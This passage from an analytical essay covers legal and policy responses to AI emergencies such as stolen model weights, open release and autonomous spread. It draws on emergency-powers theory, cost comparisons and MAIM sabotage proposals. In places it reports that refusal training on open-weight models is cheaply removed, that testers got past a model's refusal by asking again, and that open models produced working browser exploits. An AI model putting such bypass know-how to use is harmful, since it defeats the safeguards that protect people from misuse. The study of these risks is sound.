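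**The precaution may produce what it guards against.** Hamilton thought a weak executive was dangerous to liberty, because a government without enough lawful power would seize more in a crisis. Similarly, a rule might prevent officials from acting during an AI disaster, and a frightened public might then demand that they have unlimited powers. Ackerman's fear that every terrorist attack would bring harsher laws supports this concern, since each successful attack gives the government another occasion to pass them.

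Vermeule makes a similar complaint about Ackerman's remedy, which requires a larger majority for each extension of emergency powers. Legislators who know that the next vote will be harder to win may grant the powers more readily now, because they expect them to lapse. He offers this as a possibility and gives no examples. Expiring powers may still be better than permanent ones even if legislators grant them more often.

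The precaution may be useless, because officials may ignore a rule in a real crisis and judges may let them. Vermeule writes that American judges have often found "clear" permission for emergency measures in statutes that were far from clear, partly because the judges know how little they know and fear the consequences of refusing. A court might read the AI Kill Switch Act's list of steps just as broadly.

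This criticism is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials ignore the rule, since a rule they ignore cannot cause them to do too little. Both can be true only if some officials obey the rule and others don't. That is plausible, but it counts against the rule, because the careful officials would be the ones who held back.

**Courts can deal with abuse afterwards.** Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered the fear that states would tax federal contractors out of existence by pointing out that his court could stop them. This is the weakest of the four arguments against a rule that applies only to permanent steps, because a court cannot restore a wiped disk the way it can refund a tax.

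Vermeule allows that an even-handed assessment of all the risks may favour a strict rule in some areas, if officials make predictable mistakes that the rule corrects. His criticism therefore defeats a defender of the rule who lists only the ways in which officials might abuse a power, but not one who has counted the costs on both sides and still prefers the rule. In a Harvard Law School interview about his book, he said that government never offers scientific precision and that one can hardly do better than to average the views of people with sound judgment. A legislature with months to prepare could do that, but a duty officer with two hours could not.

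### Paying to keep options open

Environmental law has used the word "irreversible" for decades, and Cass Sunstein, another Harvard lawyer, has tried to explain why irreversibility should matter. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) notes that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time only runs forwards. He also distinguishes two narrower senses, in which a loss removes flexibility that somebody will want later or is the loss of something unique and irreplaceable.

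The cases in the overnight theft differ on this point. Destroyed chips are not unique, while a customer's only family photographs are, but losing the photographs does not limit anyone's future choices very much. When a model is stolen, nothing unique is lost, but everybody loses the option of keeping the model in one place.

Sunstein's advice draws on the theory of financial options. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price, and people pay for it because they don't yet know whether they will want to. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should similarly pay now to keep the ability to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze things as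 they are while new information comes in.

This supports a reversible order at 01:00. The order would delay the backup, but it would give officials a chance to find out where the traffic is going before the model is gone. The same reasoning suggests that officials should be willing to issue such orders on weak evidence when the orders would do little harm.

At 05:40 the advice is much less helpful. Leaving the disk alone preserves the option of returning the customer's files, and wiping it preserves the option of keeping the model contained, but the officer can't do both. Sunstein makes the same complaint about the strongest version of the precautionary principle, which says to avoid any step that might cause serious harm. In a passage that Vermeule quotes, he calls it "literally incoherent" because there are risks on every side and the principle forbids the steps it requires.

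Sunstein also proposes taking special precautions against catastrophic outcomes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) rests this on three grounds:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a truly catastrophic risk is.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie far in the future.
- Sometimes nobody can put a probability on the danger at all, which economists call uncertainty as opposed to risk.

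The point about delay applies best to preparation, such as writing a law or training a duty officer. Once a theft is under way, acting would bring benefits within hours. But an order immediately burdens a named company with lawyers, while the people it protects may never learn they were in danger, so an official may still have a reason to wait.

### Leaving the decision to the executive

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Vermeule went further in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about security policy after the September 2001 attacks. They argue that in an emergency judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive, which has more information and can act faster and in secret. Judges have no special skill at weighing security against liberty, and there is little reason to think their interference will improve the result. Fear can distort the judgment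 of judges and legislators as well as that of executive officials.

Vermeule also describes "libertarian panic", in which people who remember shocking abuses by past governments become irrationally afraid of justified security measures. If he is right, legislators who drafted a rule against all permanent steps soon after a scandal would be no more clear-headed than officials who acted soon after an attack.

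On this view, the reversible-only rule lets the wrong people decide. Legislators choose in advance, knowing nothing about the emergency, and their choice binds the officer who has the facts.

The argument is weaker for AI than for terrorism. Governments run intelligence services that collect secrets about terrorist groups, so the executive often knows more than a court. But in the overnight theft, the company knew far more than the officer did. The executive can act faster than a court, though having a judge on call at night would reduce that advantage.

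Posner and Vermeule were also writing mainly about how courts should review measures an executive has already taken, which is a separate question from how much power a legislature should grant. Someone can want judges to be reluctant to second-guess an order and still want the statute to forbid destroying anything under that order.

### Are officials too slow or too quick?

In Vermeule's view, the choice between a strict rule and a flexible one depends on which mistakes officials are likely to make. A rule against permanent steps corrects a tendency to overreact but worsens a tendency to hold back too long. Psychologists have found evidence of both tendencies.

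The best-known evidence that people hold back comes from *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some of the children who received it. Participants named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

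Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 children in 10,000. Most participants set a much lower limit, and those who were reluctant accepted about 5 on average. A vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000 would save 4, but on average these participants would have refused it. The pattern also appeared when Ritov and Baron asked people to decide as policy-makers for a large number of children. Psychologists call this omission bias, a tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting.

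Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb disputed the result in 2003. They argued that the way the original questions were asked had produced much of the effect, and they found little sign of it in vaccination decisions when they asked differently. Some people may also have a moral reason for the distinction, since a parent can think killing is worse than letting die without having miscalculated the risks.

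Anthony Patt and Richard Zeckhauser described the opposite tendency in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (2000). Using survey questions about environmental choices, they argued that people often prefer to act even when acting brings no more benefit than doing nothing. They thought politicians were especially prone to this because voters give credit for visible action.

In a 2007 study, Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues, including Ritov, looked at 286 penalty kicks in top-level football. Goalkeepers dived to one side about 94 percent of the time. They stopped a third of the shots when they stayed in the centre, but only about one in seven when they dived. The researchers suggest that a goalkeeper feels worse about a goal if he stood still. However, the keepers stayed in the centre only 18 times, so the one-third figure rests on six saves.

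Fear can push people towards action too. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock, or to avoid losing $20. The table gives the median answers.

| Outcome to avoid | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid far more to avoid losing money when the loss was nearly certain, but making an electric shock 99 times as likely raised what they paid to avoid it by less than half. Sunstein and Zeckhauser call this probability neglect in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011) and argue that it leads governments to take excessive measures against vivid but very unlikely dangers. An official who hears that an AI system has "gone rogue" might react to the phrase and give little thought to the 8 percent chance that the alarm is real.

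These experiments don't establish how a duty officer would behave. Most of the participants were ordinary people answering hypothetical questions, with nothing to lose and nobody to consult. Officials have training, colleagues and superiors, which could correct a bias or strengthen it. The experiments also don't show which tendency is stronger when both are present, as they would be in an AI emergency.

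The laboratory studies do suggest where each mistake is more likely. Wiping the disk at 05:40 resembles the vaccine problem, because the officer would personally harm an innocent customer to prevent a larger harm that somebody else is causing. Suspending a famous company's model after a week of alarming headlines is more like the cases of action bias, because the order is visible and looks decisive. Officials may therefore be too quick to suspend and too slow to destroy. If so, a ban on permanent steps reinforces a reluctance that officials already have and does nothing about unnecessary suspensions. But this is a guess from laboratory tasks, and a legislature would do better to look at how officials behaved in past emergencies.

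### Destroying a rival's data centres

The proposals that go furthest concern conflict between countries. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no major power could safely let a rival be the first to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the rival kept control of the system, it might gain overwhelming military power, and if it lost control, everybody would be in danger.

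They expect the threatened country to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. The sabotage would escalate in stages:

- spying on the rival's project
- covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run
- open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems
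- physical attacks on data centres

They want governments to make this standoff more stable by explaining the stages to each other, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify more of what is going on, so that nobody needs to reach the last stage.

This abandons the reversible-only rule. A government would destroy hardware in another country, before any incident, because it believed that waiting would be irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But in his scheme the air strike would enforce an international ban that countries had already agreed to, so a slow, public decision would come before the fast decision to strike.

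Critics of MAIM mostly doubt that it would work. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a country has to strike first, based on an estimate of how close its rival is to AI dominance.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count buildings and chips, but a better training method may leave no visible trace. A country could then miss the moment to act, or attack a project that was far from success. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the same year that deterrence does not require perfect information and that the alternatives are worse.

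This is the duty officer's problem at a much larger scale. In her case, a false alarm means a customer loses some files, but between nuclear powers it could start a war. The possible harm from doing nothing is also larger, so the size of the stakes does not settle whether to act.

MAIM would not help her with the overnight theft in any case. An attacker can find a data centre that draws as much power as a town, but a terabyte of stolen weights fits on a pocket-sized drive and is easy to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on security measures taken before a theft, such as protecting the weights and tracking advanced chips.

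## The case for narrow exceptions

Virginia could choose between its cedars and its apple orchards because it knew roughly what each was worth and how the disease spread. Supporters of narrow exceptions want legislators to make a similar comparison in advance for particular types of AI emergency. Because either choice can cause an irreversible loss, legislators have to consider how large and how likely each loss is.

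### Comparing two permanent losses

The comparison uses six quantities:

- p, the chance that the alarm is true
- L, the loss if the alarm is true and nobody stops the harm
- q, the chance that the reversible step would stop the harm
- s, the chance that the irreversible step would stop it
- r, the cost of the reversible step
- C, the cost of the irreversible step

Somebody pays r or C even if the alarm is false. An official who takes the reversible step therefore faces an expected cost of r + p(1 − q)L, because the loss still follows if the alarm is true and the step fails. For the irreversible step, the expected cost is C + p(1 − s)L. The irreversible step is better only if

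p(s − q)L > C − r

The left side is the extra harm that the irreversible step prevents on average, and the right side is its extra cost. This inequality extends p × d × H > K by splitting d into two probabilities that engineers can estimate separately and by including the cost of the reversible alternative.

These numbers are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars. Suppose p is 0.1, L is 1,000, r is 5 and C is 55, so the irreversible step costs 50 more than the reversible one.

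| Situation | q | s | Extra harm prevented, p(s − q)L | Better step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model still in house | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | Reversible, by 40 |
| A few known copies elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.9 | 70 | Irreversible, by 20 |
| Copies everywhere | 0.2 | 0.25 | 5 | Reversible, by 45 |

While the model is still in house, the developer can stop inference and cut the connection, which usually works, so deleting the weights adds little protection. Once a few copies are on known machines elsewhere, as at 05:40 in the overnight theft, the intruder can restart an interrupted transfer, so wiping those machines is much more likely to work than interrupting the transfer. When copies are everywhere, wiping a few machines achieves little, and this irreversible step has an expected loss of 130, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

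L is the same in all three situations, but only the known copies justify an irreversible step. A large loss is therefore not enough.

Even with known copies, the irreversible step is better only if the alarm has more than about a 7 percent chance of being true. The 01:00 alarm had about an 8 percent chance, so it would barely have qualified. By 05:40 investigators had traced a complete copy, and the probability would have been much higher. At 90 percent, the wipe would prevent 630 in extra harm for the same extra cost.

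An official who has time for two steps can do better by taking both than by taking either alone. Suppose she interrupts the transfer first. If the alarm is true, the thief defeats the interruption 80 percent of the time. If it is false, the backup software resumes the transfer by itself 10 percent of the time. If the transfer resumes, the chance that it is a theft rises from 10 percent to about 47 percent, and she then orders the wipe. This plan has an expected loss of about 22, compared with 65 for wiping at once and 85 for interrupting alone. It assumes she can see that the interruption has failed while a wipe can still work. If there isn't time for that, she has to choose one step.

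### The price of having the power

A power that is worthwhile in one emergency can still be a bad one to create. Suppose a situation with a few known copies arises once in ten years, so that the net gain of 20 is worth 2 a year. Suppose also that misuse, such as destroying a political opponent's model on a pretext, does harm of 500. The power is then worth having only if the yearly chance of misuse is below 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4 percent, which is less than one misuse every 250 years on average.

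That limit depends on the other assumptions. If the emergency came every year, the gain would be 20 a year, and the legislature could tolerate a 4 percent chance of misuse. It could also tolerate a 4 percent chance if the emergency stayed rare but legal safeguards cut the harm of a typical misuse to 50.

No track record could show that the yearly chance of misuse is below 0.4 percent. Even if it were 1 percent, which is much too high on the original numbers, there would be about a 60 percent chance of 50 years without any misuse. Supporters of an exception therefore have to show that the law makes misuse difficult or limits the damage, because officials' good conduct alone isn't enough evidence.

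The same numbers are also an argument against a wide power. Suppose each of the three situations arises once in ten years, and an official with a wide power takes the irreversible step every time. She gains 20 when the copies are known, but loses 40 when the model is still in house and 45 when copies are everywhere, for a net loss of 65 even though she acted honestly throughout. An official who always recognised the situation would avoid those losses, so the case for a narrow exception depends partly on doubting that officials can reliably recognise it under pressure.

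A narrow exception doesn't remove that problem. If an official thinks the weights have left when they are still in house, the mistake loses 40 and cancels the benefit of two correct decisions. An exception helps only if she can check in time which situation she is in.

### Limits of the comparison

Adding up expected losses requires measuring a customer's records and the spread of a dangerous model in the same unit. McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, objects to legal theorists who treat emergencies this way, including Posner and Vermeule. He argues that some goods may have no common measure, and that some people regard rights as limits on what a government may do at all. He also points out that a total doesn't show who bears the losses. If the officer wipes the disk, for example, one customer loses everything on it so that everyone else is safer.

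Compensation can partly answer the complaint about who bears the loss, but money can't replace the only copy of a family's photographs. A defender of the comparison can repeat Stone's point that inaction is also a choice, and the officer has to choose with or without numbers. That is a good reason to make the comparison, but the photographs and the stolen model are still just as hard to measure against each other.

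The formula is useless if L is infinite, and some people regard the worst AI outcomes, such as human extinction, as infinitely bad. Any chance that the alarm is true, however small, would then justify any irreversible step that is even slightly more likely to work than the alternative. A rumour would justify a wipe that removes one copy out of thousands. The irreversible step and the alternative would also both have an infinite expected loss unless one of them was certain to work, and the difference between two infinite losses is undefined.

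Acting can also risk infinite losses. Bombing a rival's data centre could start a nuclear war, and an emergency government might never give up its powers. If those outcomes are infinitely bad too, the official can only compare the chances of disaster under each choice, and smaller harms no longer affect the decision.

A very large but finite loss causes a milder version of the same difficulty. If L is 10,000, the irreversible step becomes the better choice while the model is still in house, and equals the alternative when copies are everywhere. If L is a million, a difference of only 0.001 between s and q justifies destruction. Nobody can estimate these chances that precisely, so for the largest losses the formula's result depends on guesses.

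*Chaos and Rules* (Oren Gross, 2003) describes how some philosophers set catastrophes apart from ordinary moral reasoning. Charles Fried held that some rights are absolute but thought it "fanatical" to respect them when killing one innocent person would save a whole nation. In such cases, he said, the usual categories of right and wrong no longer apply. Frederick Schauer objected that this gives no guidance when the loss is very large but falls short of catastrophe. A stolen model could well cause a loss of that size, so an official could not rely on the philosophers' exception for guidance.

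### An exception written in advance

One way to allow an exception is to write it into law before the emergency. The California Supreme Court had no such law to apply when it decided *Surocco v. Geary* in 1853, so it relied on the common law.

On 24 December 1849, John Geary, the alcalde, or chief magistrate, of San Francisco, had a house and store blown up with gunpowder to stop a fire that was spreading through the city. The owners, Pascal Surocco and others, were still carrying out their goods and could have saved more if Geary had let them continue. They sued him personally for $65,000, and the trial court awarded them $7,500.

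The Supreme Court of California reversed the award. It held that a person who destroys a house "in good faith, and under apparent necessity" to stop a fire is not personally liable to the owner. Otherwise, the court reasoned, one stubborn owner could let a whole city burn by refusing to give up a building that was certain to burn anyway. The fire had reached the site within minutes and spread beyond it.

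The judges also refused compensation for goods that the owners might have saved. If officials had to pay for such goods, they would often wait while people emptied their houses, and by then the demolition would be useless. The officer at 05:40 is in the same position, because saving an image of the disk would take longer than the thief needs to finish the theft.

In another way her choice is harder than Geary's. The owners would have lost the house whether or not he blew it up, so his decision made them lose little more than the goods. The other customer's files are in no danger unless she orders the wipe.

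*Surocco v. Geary* lets the person on the spot decide and a court review the decision later. Whoever destroyed the building must pay if there was no apparent or actual necessity, and in every case the necessity "must be clearly shown". Since apparent necessity is enough, the rule also seems to protect an official who had good reason to think destruction was necessary but was wrong. The judges didn't have to apply it to such an official, because Geary had been right about the fire.

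In *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), another owner sued the city over a building that the alcalde blew up during the same fire. Referees found that the fire would not inevitably have destroyed the building, but the court held that the city was not liable, as *Correas v. City of San Francisco* (1851) confirms. Together with Geary's case, this means that an owner could recover nothing if an official reasonably thought a demolition was necessary, even if the building might have survived. In a later case, the California Supreme Court wrote that a government must pay when its use of the police power, its general power to protect the public, goes beyond "proper bounds".

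The *Surocco* judges admitted that irresponsible people might use their rule to destroy property without need. They hoped the legislature would specify how officials could destroy buildings and how owners would be compensated.

Such a statute already existed elsewhere. *American Print Works v Lawrence*, an 1847 New Jersey decision that the California judges cited, concerned a law that named certain officers and made their judgment of necessity conclusive. Other citizens could still destroy a building to stop a fire, but they were responsible if they misjudged the need. The court found nothing unconstitutional in this arrangement, though it acknowledged that people might disagree about whether the law should have compensated the owners.

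An AI statute could also specify the officer, the situation, the permitted step and who pays. Its main advantage is that other people would know they could lawfully help. The duty officer can't wipe the disk without the developer's engineers. They would be breaking into another company's machine, and their lawyers may tell them to refuse an order that no law supports. Bludworth had a similar problem in 1666, when he complained to Pepys that people would not obey him.

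The New Jersey example also shows the danger of making an officer's judgment conclusive. No court can correct it, and the owner of a wrongly wiped machine has no way to show that there was no emergency. A statute could instead protect an officer who acts reasonably and still let a court decide whether the government owes the owner money. That would remove the officer's fear of a lawsuit without making the owner pay for the officer's mistake.

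### Breaking the law openly

Gross, then a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposed a different kind of exception. Under his "extra-legal measures" model, the prohibition stays in place, with no exceptions written into the law. An official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a calamity may commit it, but she must say openly what she did and why. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve the act or punish her.

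Approval can take several forms. Legislators may pass an act of indemnity, which protects officials from legal claims, or voters may re-elect the person responsible. A prosecutor may decline to bring charges, a jury may refuse to convict, or a president may grant a pardon. If nobody approves, that person may lose their job, pay damages or go to prison.

Gross had wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks in mind. He rejected the view that ordinary law should apply unchanged in a crisis, because governments will break it anyway and pretend otherwise. He also distrusted special emergency laws, because their powers tend to outlast the danger and become part of normal government. An official who breaks the law openly creates no new power for her successor.

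Gross's model separates the question of which action will do the most good from the question of whether that action is still a serious wrong. An official can choose the right action in practice and still have to answer for the wrong. Gross therefore differs from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who thought that rulers could act without a law, or even against one, for the public good. On Gross's reading, Locke thought a good result settled both questions.

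His clearest example is *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During hostilities with France, Congress authorised the president to have ships sailing to French ports seized. President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them. Captain George Little seized a Danish-flagged ship, the *Flying Fish*, on its way from a French port. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a presidential order could not make the seizure lawful, and Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807.

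This separates the illegal act from the later approval, as Gross wants. However, Little was following an order, so he is a poor example of an official who knowingly breaks the law and then asks the public to forgive him. President Thomas Jefferson is a better one. After a British warship attacked an American one while Congress was in recess, he spent money on munitions without congressional approval, and then asked Congress to approve the spending.

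Gross also quotes an 1824 opinion by Justice Joseph Story in *The Apollon*. Story accepted that a government might need to act outside the law to prevent "an irreparable mischief". He wrote that a court should still find the act illegal and compensate the victim, and that the legislature could then protect the official from the cost. If the officer at 05:40 followed this model, she would order the wipe, report it in the morning and leave the customer free to sue. Congress or a state legislature might pay the damages on her behalf, but she could not count on it.

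Gross wants that uncertainty to discourage officials from acting illegally for minor reasons, and he thinks they will still act if the stakes are high enough. But the officer bears the risk personally, while almost all the benefit of stopping the theft goes to other people. If McKean's story about the Lord Mayor is true, half of London burned because he had a similar fear.

The risk may be smaller in practice than an official fears. Gross acknowledges that in the United States the government almost always pays when somebody sues an official personally for violating the Constitution. His model is therefore a weaker deterrent for officials who know this, while cautious officials who don't may still hold back.

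### Criticism of Gross

Gross discusses several objections to his model, including Justice Louis Brandeis's warning that a government that breaks the law teaches its citizens to do the same. He admits that the model sets no limit on what the public may approve. If people are willing to ratify an atrocity, he writes, no other model of emergency powers is likely to help much either.

In *The compulsion of legality*, David Dyzenhaus (2009) argues that a government must rule through law even in an emergency. Otherwise it either hides the power of a political elite behind an appearance of legality or accepts that law does not ultimately limit its rulers. He equally criticises laws that authorise officials to act without legal controls. He describes martial law as a "legal black hole", an absence of law that law itself creates.

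The same complaint could apply to a badly written AI exception. The British clause's power to take "any other action necessary", for example, sets few limits in advance. An exception limited to one specified step in one situation is much less open to this complaint.

Vermeule doubts that any drafter can meet Dyzenhaus's standard. *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) argues that gaps in legal control are built into American administrative law, and that trying to remove them all is utopian. He also observes that courts can adjust words such as "unreasonable" during an emergency to give officials more room (quoted in Poole 2008, *Constitutional Exceptionalism and the Common Law*). A rule allowing destruction when no reversible step "can reasonably work" would be easy to stretch, and a judge would have less to adjust if the rule instead required engineers to have tried a disconnection and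 recorded its failure.

Poole, a lawyer at the London School of Economics, criticises Gross for a different reason. He thinks Gross's officials are still acting within constitutional rules, though of a lower order, because Gross expects them to explain themselves, face lawsuits and seek approval. He also doubts that modern governments separate normal law from emergencies as neatly as Gross's model needs, since most emergency powers now come from ordinary statutes. He adds that a constitution changes during an emergency, so the old rules may not return unchanged when it ends.

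McCardle is more concerned about the victim. Suppose the customer sues over the lost records and wins. If the legislature then passes an act of indemnity, the customer keeps the money, but the public has declared that the officer did right. McCardle argues that this deprives victims of a final, authoritative statement that somebody wronged them. He would let the executive act against a statute only when a court finds that the action is consistent with fundamental constitutional principles. The customer would then get a clear answer, but the officer would still have to act at 05:40 without knowing how the court would rule.

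### Choosing between the two forms

A legislature can use both forms. It could write an exception for the foreseeable case of stolen copies on known machines, and leave an official who faces an unforeseen emergency to act illegally and then ask for approval. The New Jersey court described a similar combination, in which named officers had legal protection and everyone else acted at their own risk.

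Comparing expected losses gives a rough idea of when the written exception is worth adding. Suppose that, without legal permission, officials would take the irreversible step in only one in four emergencies that justify it. Gross's model then yields a gain of 5 per decade and the written exception a gain of 20, a difference of 1.5 a year. If misuse does harm of 500, the written exception is better if it adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of misuse.

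If officials would act in three out of four such emergencies anyway, the limit falls to 0.1 percentage points. The case for writing an exception into law therefore depends on how often officials would hold back without one. The vaccine experiments suggest that people are reluctant to harm one person to protect many, but they do not show how an official would respond to a stolen model while consulting a lawyer.

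## How permanent theft, open release and autonomous spread are

Critics of the reversible-only rule assume that nobody can undo a theft, an open release or an AI system's spread to other computers. The comparison of expected losses depends on the same assumption, because it uses one number, L, for the harm if nobody stops the emergency. But a thief can keep a stolen model for decades even if it is almost worthless to him after a year, so the size of L depends on how long the model stays useful as well as how long the copy exists.

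### Four kinds of permanence

An AI emergency can leave four things behind, and they don't all last equally long:

- The copy is the file of weights. It survives as long as one holder keeps it, and nobody can prove that the last holder has deleted it.
- The capability is what the weights let their holder do, such as find security holes in other people's software. It doesn't wear out, but it gives the holder less of an advantage once other people can do the same.
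- Loss of control may be temporary, since people may find a way, at some cost, to direct or stop the system again.
- The harm is the damage that somebody, or the system itself, does. A bank can refill an account that a thief emptied, but nobody can reverse a death.

Any of these can occur without the others. If police arrest a thief before he runs a stolen model, a copy may survive somewhere even though nobody has been harmed. If a customer uses a hosted model to plan a fatal attack, the deaths are permanent although the weights never left the developer.

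### Why nobody can take back a stolen copy

In the overnight theft, deleting one stolen copy would not show that no others existed. A court could order the thief to delete every copy, but it couldn't check that the thief had obeyed.

The best-known real case is the leak of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta announced the models in February 2023 and offered them to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already passing the files directly between computers. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had made a version run on an ordinary laptop, and researchers at Stanford University had spent less than $600 further training the smallest model to follow instructions.

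Meta never recovered the leaked files, but they soon mattered much less. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released the stronger Llama 2 for almost anybody to download, and few people had any further reason to want the leaked version.

In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. Neither leak involved the strongest model of its time.

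Public reports up to late November 2026 appear to include no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, though several incidents put the companies' secrets at risk. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that U.S. federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A recorder would not capture weights, but people familiar with the company also told the newspaper that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

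The same month, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. Thezvi wrote that there had been no major damage because testers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins so far.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief leaves the original in place and has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers the theft may not announce it.

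### What a thief still needs

A thief also needs software that can run the model, chips to run it on and someone who can set them up. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each needs about a terabyte of fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, so eight could hold the model. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, they would cost about $17,500 a month. A criminal gang could afford that for its own use, but offering the model to millions of customers would take thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

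Some criminals avoid the expense of running a model by stealing access to one that somebody else is running. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy in the summer of 2026 that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests. One group tried to use the supposed model to plan and carry out computer break-ins. An owner who discovers such a theft can close the opening and cut off the thieves at once. Stealing access is therefore much easier to reverse than stealing weights, though the break-ins may already have done damage.

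A thief with the weights escapes that control, along with the developer's monitoring and account bans. He can also remove much of the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that basic techniques do this cheaply on models whose weights are public, and the same should be true of stolen ones. But he lacks the developer's staff, training data and next model, so his copy falls behind unless he can improve it himself.

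### How quickly the thief's lead disappears

A stolen model gives its holder an advantage only until other people can get something equally good. The easiest substitute is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers measure how far open models trail closed ones by checking how much earlier closed models reached the same score.

*Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Such figures are uncertain, as Kimi K2.6 shows. The Chinese company Moonshot released this open-weight model in April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). But the range of uncertainty around its score runs from about 148 to 159, which includes both GPT-5 and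 GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart.

AISI gave an estimate for general abilities in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sums up two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It later looked separately at hacking in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The four estimates are close:

| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Lag of open models |
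|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | December 2025 | General abilities, using other organisations' data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |

These figures put a rough limit on the harm a theft adds. Suppose a stolen model lets criminals do an extra $10 million of damage a month, and an equally capable open model will appear in six months. After that, criminals could use the open model instead, so the theft adds about $60 million of damage even if the stolen copy lasts forever. An official estimating L should use that figure, not all the damage criminals might ever do with the model.

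Even with this limit, a single attack within those six months could kill thousands of people, and those deaths would be permanent. The lag also starts when a model is released, so stealing an unreleased model gives a thief a longer lead, and stealing one released five months ago may give almost none.

Averages may also understate closed models' lead in the most dangerous skills. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was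 also far behind the leading American models and failed the hardest tests, according to The Decoder.

A rival can narrow the gap without stealing a better model's weights by training its own model on the better model's answers, a method called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security company Xint claims a flaw in OpenAI's service let researchers move a model's recorded reasoning to another model, which could make distillation cheaper. An order to delete stolen weights would not affect a rival that used distillation, because it would have no stolen copy to delete.

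Once open models catch up with a stolen model, the thief loses its advantage, but the world is no safer because everyone, including the thief, then has the capability. AISI points out that a delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. A theft takes away some of that time.

### Open release

After an open release, the developer can take down its own download page but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. According to AISI, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, cut off individual users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, and these options are "lost permanently".

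AISI's tests suggest that the remaining safeguards do little. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past this by asking a few more times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing. Such models are also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

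Open models can already do damage, and nobody can prevent it by withdrawing the models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can stop each attack by delivering the fix sooner, but it can't remove the model's ability to produce more attacks.

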